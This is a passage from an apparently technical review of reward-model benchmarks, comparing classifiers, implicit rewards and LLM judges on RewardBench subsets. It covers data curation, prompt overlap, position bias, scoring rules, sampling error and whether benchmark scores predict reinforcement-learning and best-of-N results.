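A Llama 3 classifier from the OffsetBias team also did well, scoring 81.8. But the three collections differ in much more than their share of OffsetBias, and the paper doesn't report the obvious test of training on the mixture without OffsetBias.

Liu and colleagues later trained reward models on individual public collections, and those trained on single components of the Skywork mixture did poorly. The model trained only on OffsetBias averaged 55.3 on RewardBench 2, and the one trained only on Magpie Ultra, the source of about a third of the Skywork pairs, averaged 40.0. Skywork's 8B classifier, trained on the full mixture, averaged 73.1. OffsetBias may teach a classifier to resist attractive wrong answers, but the classifier evidently needs other data to learn to recognize good ones.

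The loss function mattered much less than the data. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on the same 80,000 pairs with eight different losses, and its Chat Hard scores ranged from 87.3 to 91.8. With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, it scored 91.4. Replacing Preference 700K with the Skywork mixture raised the same base model's score by almost 20 points.

### Overlap with the benchmark

The first version of the Skywork mixture overlapped with RewardBench. The RewardBench team warned Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might match prompts in the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B generated those prompts, and the team suspects that the model's own training data included benchmark prompts. Some of the benchmark's LLMBar prompts, for instance, come from Alpaca, a widely used training set.

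Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which cut overlapping prompts from 5,402 to 445, and retrained both classifiers. On Chat Hard, the 8B model rose from 87.3 to 88.4 and the 27B model fell from 91.4 to 89.9. Both overall averages rose slightly. Preference 700K contains 15,349 overlapping prompts, yet training on it gave the lowest Chat Hard scores. Prompt overlap therefore explains little of Skywork's success.

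Focus is a further check because its prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with a chatbot. Skywork's 8B classifier scored 96.2 on Focus before the clean-up and 94.1 after it, which was still higher than every judge in the table of top models.

Even developers who never train on a benchmark's prompts can raise their score more than the skill it is supposed to measure, if they keep whichever data and settings improve the score. Malik and colleagues suspect that this happened with the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agree less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which they see as a sign of "potential of metric capture". This evidence is only suggestive, because the team's own models share one training recipe and vary widely in quality, and both would tend to make the two sets of scores agree.

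Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. In 2024, the Skywork team refined the mixture further and raised its 8B classifier's RewardBench average from 92.5 to 95.5. It held back the new model, partly because it couldn't tell whether the gain was real or a result of overfitting.

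### Twenty-six million pairs

More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference collections. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 31.3 to 66.7. A model trained on all the collections together scored 65.8, slightly below the best model trained on a single collection.

The team therefore concentrated on checking labels. For each pair, a language model listed the qualities the user seemed to want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two answers. Human annotators used these to verify a small set of pairs, and strong language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. After eight rounds, the team used the resulting reward models to filter the remaining millions of pairs.

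Over those eight rounds, the average benchmark score of a classifier trained on the unchecked data rose only from 70.0 to 72.2. The score rose from 73.0 to 83.0 with checked and corrected labels, and ended at about 74.5 with automatic checking and no human guidance. The gain from human checking also depended on the guidelines and tools. Human checking without them added 0.4 points to a starting score of 71.0. Checking with the written qualities and guidelines added 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which also allowed search engines and other tools, added 3.2.

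This may be relevant to instruction following because many of these labels record which answer better met a written standard, rather than which answer someone liked, as ordinary preference labels do. The classifier is trained on these judgments without being given the standard.

The training data alone did not produce the Precise IF score of 66.2, because all seven classifiers in the main series were trained on the same 26 million pairs and six of them scored much lower.

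| Base model | Precise IF | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.6 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 | 98.4 |

On Focus, scores level off at three or four billion parameters. On Precise IF, only Llama 3.1 8B stands out. It also beats Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, 92.8 to 82.6, so its advantage isn't limited to checkable constraints.

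The curation method may have favored Llama 3.1 8B. In each round, the team looked for pairs similar to those that its current reward model got wrong. If that reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B, the final data would be best suited to correcting that base model's particular mistakes. Repeating the curation with a Qwen model would test this.

### Implicit rewards: Zephyr and Tülu 2

The evidence on implicit rewards is older and less controlled, and comes from DPO-trained chat models that Lambert and colleagues tested for the first RewardBench. The first two models in the table, Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta, both start from Mistral 7B and differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, the preference data.

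| Model | Base model | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | Gemma 7B | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | Llama 2 7B | 56.1 | 73.3 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | Llama 2 13B | 58.3 | 78.2 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Llama 2 70B | 60.5 | 83.9 |

Filtering lowered the Safety score by 13 points but changed the Chat Hard score by only 0.2. Lambert and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of refusals from the data. This uneven effect fits the classifiers' results on Focus and Factuality.

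Zephyr scored 13 points lower on Chat Hard with Gemma as its base model than with Mistral, which put it at about the level of guessing. The drop can't be attributed to the base model alone, because the two Zephyr models also had different instruction tuning before DPO. The same applies to the roughly six-point gap between Zephyr and the 7B version of Tülu 2.

The 13-point difference also probably doesn't measure instruction following. In Lambert and colleagues' breakdown of Chat Hard, the Gemma version and Tülu 2 13B scored almost the same on the Natural pairs (74.0 and 75.0), but on the Neighbor pairs the Gemma version scored 44.0 and Tülu 71.6. The Neighbor pairs account for nearly all of the difference between their Chat Hard totals. Scoring plainer answers higher helps on those pairs, so a new base model may have changed how the implicit reward scores style more than how well it checks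 an answer against the prompt.

Model size had a modest effect. With the training data fixed, going from 7B to 70B raised Tülu 2's Chat Hard score by 4.4 points. The Qwen1.5 chat models didn't improve steadily with size, scoring 69.1 at 7B, 70.2 at 14B and 66.0 at 72B.

### When a higher-ranked classifier trains a worse model

A classifier's base model and training data affect both its rank and how useful it is for training a language model. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their classifiers to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised that average only to 54.5. A classifier built on Tulu 3 SFT itself scored 55.6 but raised the average to 60.7.

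A mismatch between the classifiers' training data and the PPO prompts had a similar but smaller effect. Two classifiers built on Tulu 3 SFT but trained only on Skywork pairs raised the average to 57.0 and 58.5 with PPO prompts from the Tulu mixture.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted results much better in best-of-N sampling, where the language model's weights don't change. The Llama-based classifier that was nearly useless for PPO gave the best result of the 17, and across 113 reward models the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the top-ranked model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that model itself.

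## How benchmark design and scoring rules move the rankings

The same reward model's score can vary by ten points or more depending on how testers prompt a judge, in what order they show it the answers and which prompts they include. Some of these decisions affect only models that read several answers at once, so they can change the gap between judges and classifiers.

### Choosing or rating

Malik and colleagues tested each judge on RewardBench 2 in two formats, choosing and rating, and published only the better result. Nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge, and they wanted to give judges the best chance. A classifier gets only one attempt, and a second attempt helps even a judge that is equally good at both formats, because the higher of two scores is partly luck. On a subset as small as Precise IF, that luck could raise a judge's score by up to about two points.

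The judge gets 0.5 points if the right answer's rating ties for first place with that of one wrong answer, 0.33 if it ties with two and 0.25 if all four tie. Picking at random among the tied answers would give the same score on average. However, the judge gets no extra credit for slightly preferring the right answer when a ten-point scale is too coarse to express that preference.

The team doesn't publish separate scores for the two formats, but some totals suggest which one was used. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.3 on Precise IF corresponds to 88.5 of the 160 prompts, and GPT-4.1's 39.7 to 63.5. A judge that only names the best answer can't earn half a point through a tie, so these two scores probably came from ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54.4 corresponds to 87 whole prompts, which fits either format.

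The older LLMBar pairs do have scores in both formats. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had judges either compare the two answers directly or rate each one from 0 to 9, with ties counting as half correct. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT gave both answers the same rating in 41% to 54% of cases, depending on the group of pairs. GPT-4 tied less often, but still did so on 32% of the Neighbor pairs. Its average accuracy was 77.2% in both formats, but counting ties as failures would have lowered its rating accuracy on the Neighbor pairs from 63.8% to about 48%.

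For GPT-4, the wording of the prompt mattered much more than the format. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Format | Prompt | Natural | Neighbor | All adversarial groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Plain | 93.5 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| Comparing | With rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Comparing | With rules, reasoning first | 94.5 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| Comparing | With rules, own questions and own answer | 96.0 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
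| Rating | Plain | 90.0 | 63.8 | 74.0 |
| Rating | With rules | 92.0 | 78.0 | 80.8 |

One rule is that the judge must first check whether an answer carries out the instruction. In the fourth row, GPT-4 also writes up to three questions specific to the instruction and its own answer to the prompt before it compares the answers. Asking for reasoning first lowered the score because the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

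These differences are large enough to change which family leads. In the first RewardBench, the classifier ArmoRM scored 67.9 on the Neighbor pairs and the implicit reward Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 83.6. GPT-4 scored below both with the plain prompt, between them with the rules, and above both with its own questions and answer.

Users of RewardBench 2 also run it in different ways. According to the code's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the judge chooses among four answers by default but can be set to rate them instead. A developer who runs only the default may get a lower score than the published table would give the same judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four answers, has the judge choose one, averages three runs and leaves out the Ties subset, so its averages aren't comparable with the official ones.

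Even the official scores have changed. In the paper's updated table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.9 on Precise IF, 15 points higher than in the original, while the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are unchanged. Google may have released a newer model under the same name between the two tests.

### The order of the answers

Researchers have known about position bias since they began using language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for it with pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers and found that most judges favoured whichever came first. The bias also affects rankings of longer lists. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of ranking a whole list and found the most position bias when the judge gave its ranking directly.

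JudgeBench therefore gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. For RewardAnything-8B, Wang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 65.1% when the right answer came second, compared with 77.1% when it came first and 62.6% in both orders. The full breakdown follows by subtraction:

| Right answer shown first | Right answer shown second | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
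| Judge right | Judge right | 62.6 |
| Judge right | Judge wrong | 14.5 |
| Judge wrong | Judge right | 2.5 |
| Judge wrong | Judge wrong | 20.4 |

The judge changed its verdict in 17% of pairs, and in most of those it picked the first answer both times. Its average over the two orders is 71.1%, which is 8.5 points above its official score. Those 8.5 points are half of the 17, and the same relation holds for any judge that always names a winner:

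accuracy in both orders = average accuracy − ½ × share of changed verdicts

The last term is zero for ordinary classifiers, implicit rewards and judges that rate one answer at a time. The other answer isn't in the input, so swapping the two can't change either score.

The scoring rule decides which family ranks higher in this JudgeBench comparison. Two of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested scored 68.9 and 66.9. RewardAnything-8B ranks below both under the official rule but would rank above both if JudgeBench used the average.

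A good argument for the strict rule is that it gives zero to a judge that always picks the first answer, while averaging gives that judge 50%. Falcon-180B-Chat behaved much like this on LLMBar. When Zeng and colleagues asked it to reason before choosing, it averaged 51.7%, but it chose the same answer in both orders for only 12% of pairs. By the formula above, its strict score would be 7.7%.

The strict rule removes many of a judge's lucky guesses but none of a classifier's. A fairer comparison between families would report average accuracy and the share of changed verdicts separately, as Zeng and colleagues do.

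The penalty varies widely among judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often each of 21 judges chose the first position, and how far that share was from 50%. The deviation was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The reasoning models and the strongest general models had the least bias, and small, cheap models had the most.

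An overall share near 50% for the first answer can hide position biases that cancel out across questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which isn't significantly different from an even split. But when each question was tested separately, answer order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29. The strict rule would count every resulting change of verdict against the judge, even if the changes favoured both positions equally.

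A classifier is no longer immune to the order of the answers if it reads both together. SteamSHP is one such model, and the leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face list it as a custom classifier. Its choice changed with the order in about 10% of LLMBar pairs, slightly more often than GPT-4's did with the plain prompt.

### Pairs selected to fool ChatGPT

LLMBar's adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard. To select them, Zeng and colleagues generated candidate pairs and ran four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm on each one, with the two responses in both orders. They discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, then checked the remaining pairs by hand. They didn't apply the ChatGPT filter to the Natural pairs.

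The filter had a large effect on ChatGPT's own score. With a plain prompt, it got 79.0% on the Natural pairs and 32.0% on the adversarial ones. Zeng and colleagues point out that the filtering makes the test harder for ChatGPT-based judges.

Building a test from the pairs that one judge gets wrong can also lower the scores of other models that share its mistakes. Suppose the filtering judge gets 800 of 1,000 candidate pairs right, and the test keeps the other 200. A second judge also gets 800 right, but shares half of its 200 mistakes with the first. A classifier gets only 700 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to either judge's. On the 200 pairs in the test, the second judge scores 50% and the classifier 70%, although the second judge is more accurate on the full set.

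On the real pairs, classifiers can share ChatGPT's mistakes, as judges do. Zeng and colleagues tested two AlpacaFarm classifiers, one trained on people's preferences and the other on language models' preferences. They scored similarly on the Natural pairs (70.0 and 68.0), but on Neighbor the classifier trained on people's preferences scored 38.1 and the other scored 17.9. The lower-scoring classifier may have learned the language models' mistakes from its training labels. Filtering pairs with a judge can therefore lower classifiers' scores too, depending on whether people or language models labelled their training data.

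A simple preference for short text would help a model on both Neighbor and GPTInst, where the wrong answers are much longer than the right ones. According to the Hugging Face notes, wrong answers on Neighbor average 712 characters and right answers 287, including the prompt. On GPTInst the averages are 1,623 and 735.

Length therefore doesn't explain why the implicit reward Tülu-2-DPO-70B scored 70.9 on Neighbor but only 34.8 on GPTInst. The gap might instead come from who wrote the wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote all of them for GPTInst, whereas those on Neighbor come from ChatGPT, people and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. An implicit reward that had learned to favour ChatGPT's style would do worse on GPTInst, though nobody has tested this explanation.

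Malik and colleagues didn't filter Focus against any model, so it is probably easier than the LLMBar pairs that inspired it. That may explain part of the classifiers' jump from near chance on LLMBar in 2024 to above 90 on Focus in 2025, but it can't explain all of the jump, because Skywork's later classifier scored 88.1 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

### Sampling error on 160 prompts

The 160 prompts in Precise IF are a small sample of all the prompts that the subset could have contained, and a different 160 would have given each model a different score. Suppose a model succeeds on each prompt with probability p. A single result, 1 or 0, then has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

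SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 42% is typical for Precise IF. Its standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/160) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.6 points, either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 34% to 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash led the best classifier in the original table by 55.3 to 45.0. Each score has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The 10.3-point lead is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about once in 16 comparisons. This calculation also ignores that both models were the best of several, and the top score in a group is usually due partly to luck.

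The same method gives very different results for other comparisons between the best judge and the best classifier:

| Subset | Leader | Best of the other family | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise IF, original table | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 55.3 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, 45.0 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Precise IF, updated table | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 66.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
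| Focus, original table | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, 97.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 92.1 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

The classifiers' lead on Focus is far too large to be sampling error. On Precise IF, sampling error could explain either family's lead, including the one that Skywork's classifier now holds in the benchmark's own table. But that classifier's 21-point lead over URM, the best classifier in the original table, is about 3.9 standard errors. The evidence that classifiers have improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the best classifier beats the best judge.

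Many of the smaller differences on Precise IF come from only a few of its 160 prompts. For example, Malik and colleagues' 8B and 70B Llama classifiers differ by 2.5 points, which is four prompts. The subset would need about 770 prompts for a five-point gap between two models to reach 1.96 standard errors. *Beyond Rubrics* tests on only 60 of the prompts because it sets aside the other 100 for developing its judging instructions. At a score of 50%, 60 prompts give a standard error of about 6.5 points.

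A paired test would make better use of the 160 prompts. The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but both models took the same test, and some prompts are hard for every model. A paired test leaves out the prompts on which both models succeeded or both failed. Let b be the number that only the judge got right, and c the number that only the classifier got right. The lead in standard errors is then approximately

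z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 88 prompts, not counting a half-point, and URM on 72, so b − c is 16. If their successes were unrelated, b + c would be about 81 and z about 1.8. If they mostly succeeded on the same prompts, with, say, b = 30 and c = 14, z would be 2.4 and the lead would pass the threshold. The published totals are compatible with both. The test requires each model's result on each prompt, and Stanford's item-by-item database for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues contains such results.

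Sampling error affects rankings most where scores are close together. *Reliability without Validity* found that 21 judges' chance-corrected agreement scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Neighbouring ranks on MT-Bench were 0.6 points apart on average, so a judge could move several places there by chance.

### Predicting practical results

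Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results on seven other tests, which cover mathematics, code, general knowledge, reasoning, chat and, through IFEval, instruction following. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

The correlation was lower for IFEval, the most relevant of the seven tests. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results also correlate less with the other practical tests, so the skill may be partly separate from general quality. The overall ranking is therefore a weaker guide than 0.87 suggests for a developer choosing a reward model to pick answers that obey constraints.

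A wide range of model quality also makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The paper lists both scores for the 17 classifiers the team used in reinforcement learning, and their correlation is about 0.92. Three of the 17 are very poor, and the group includes models that the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.66. Most developers choose among decent models, so the lower figure is closer to their situation. The negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found for the first RewardBench also came from top models only.

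The team chose Tulu 3 8B SFT to write the answers because it is fairly weak. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, so the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the practical tests no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 therefore applies to choosing among a weak model's answers. It also pools all the reward models, so it doesn't show whether a judge and a classifier with equal scores would be equally useful.

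Once a classifier is reasonably good, its ranking does little to predict how well reinforcement learning with it will work. Nine of the 17 classifiers shared both base model and data with the language model being trained. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language model's average on nine tasks after training was always between 59.5 and 60.7. Training with the lowest-scoring of the nine led to an average of 60.2, and training with the highest-scoring led to 59.8.
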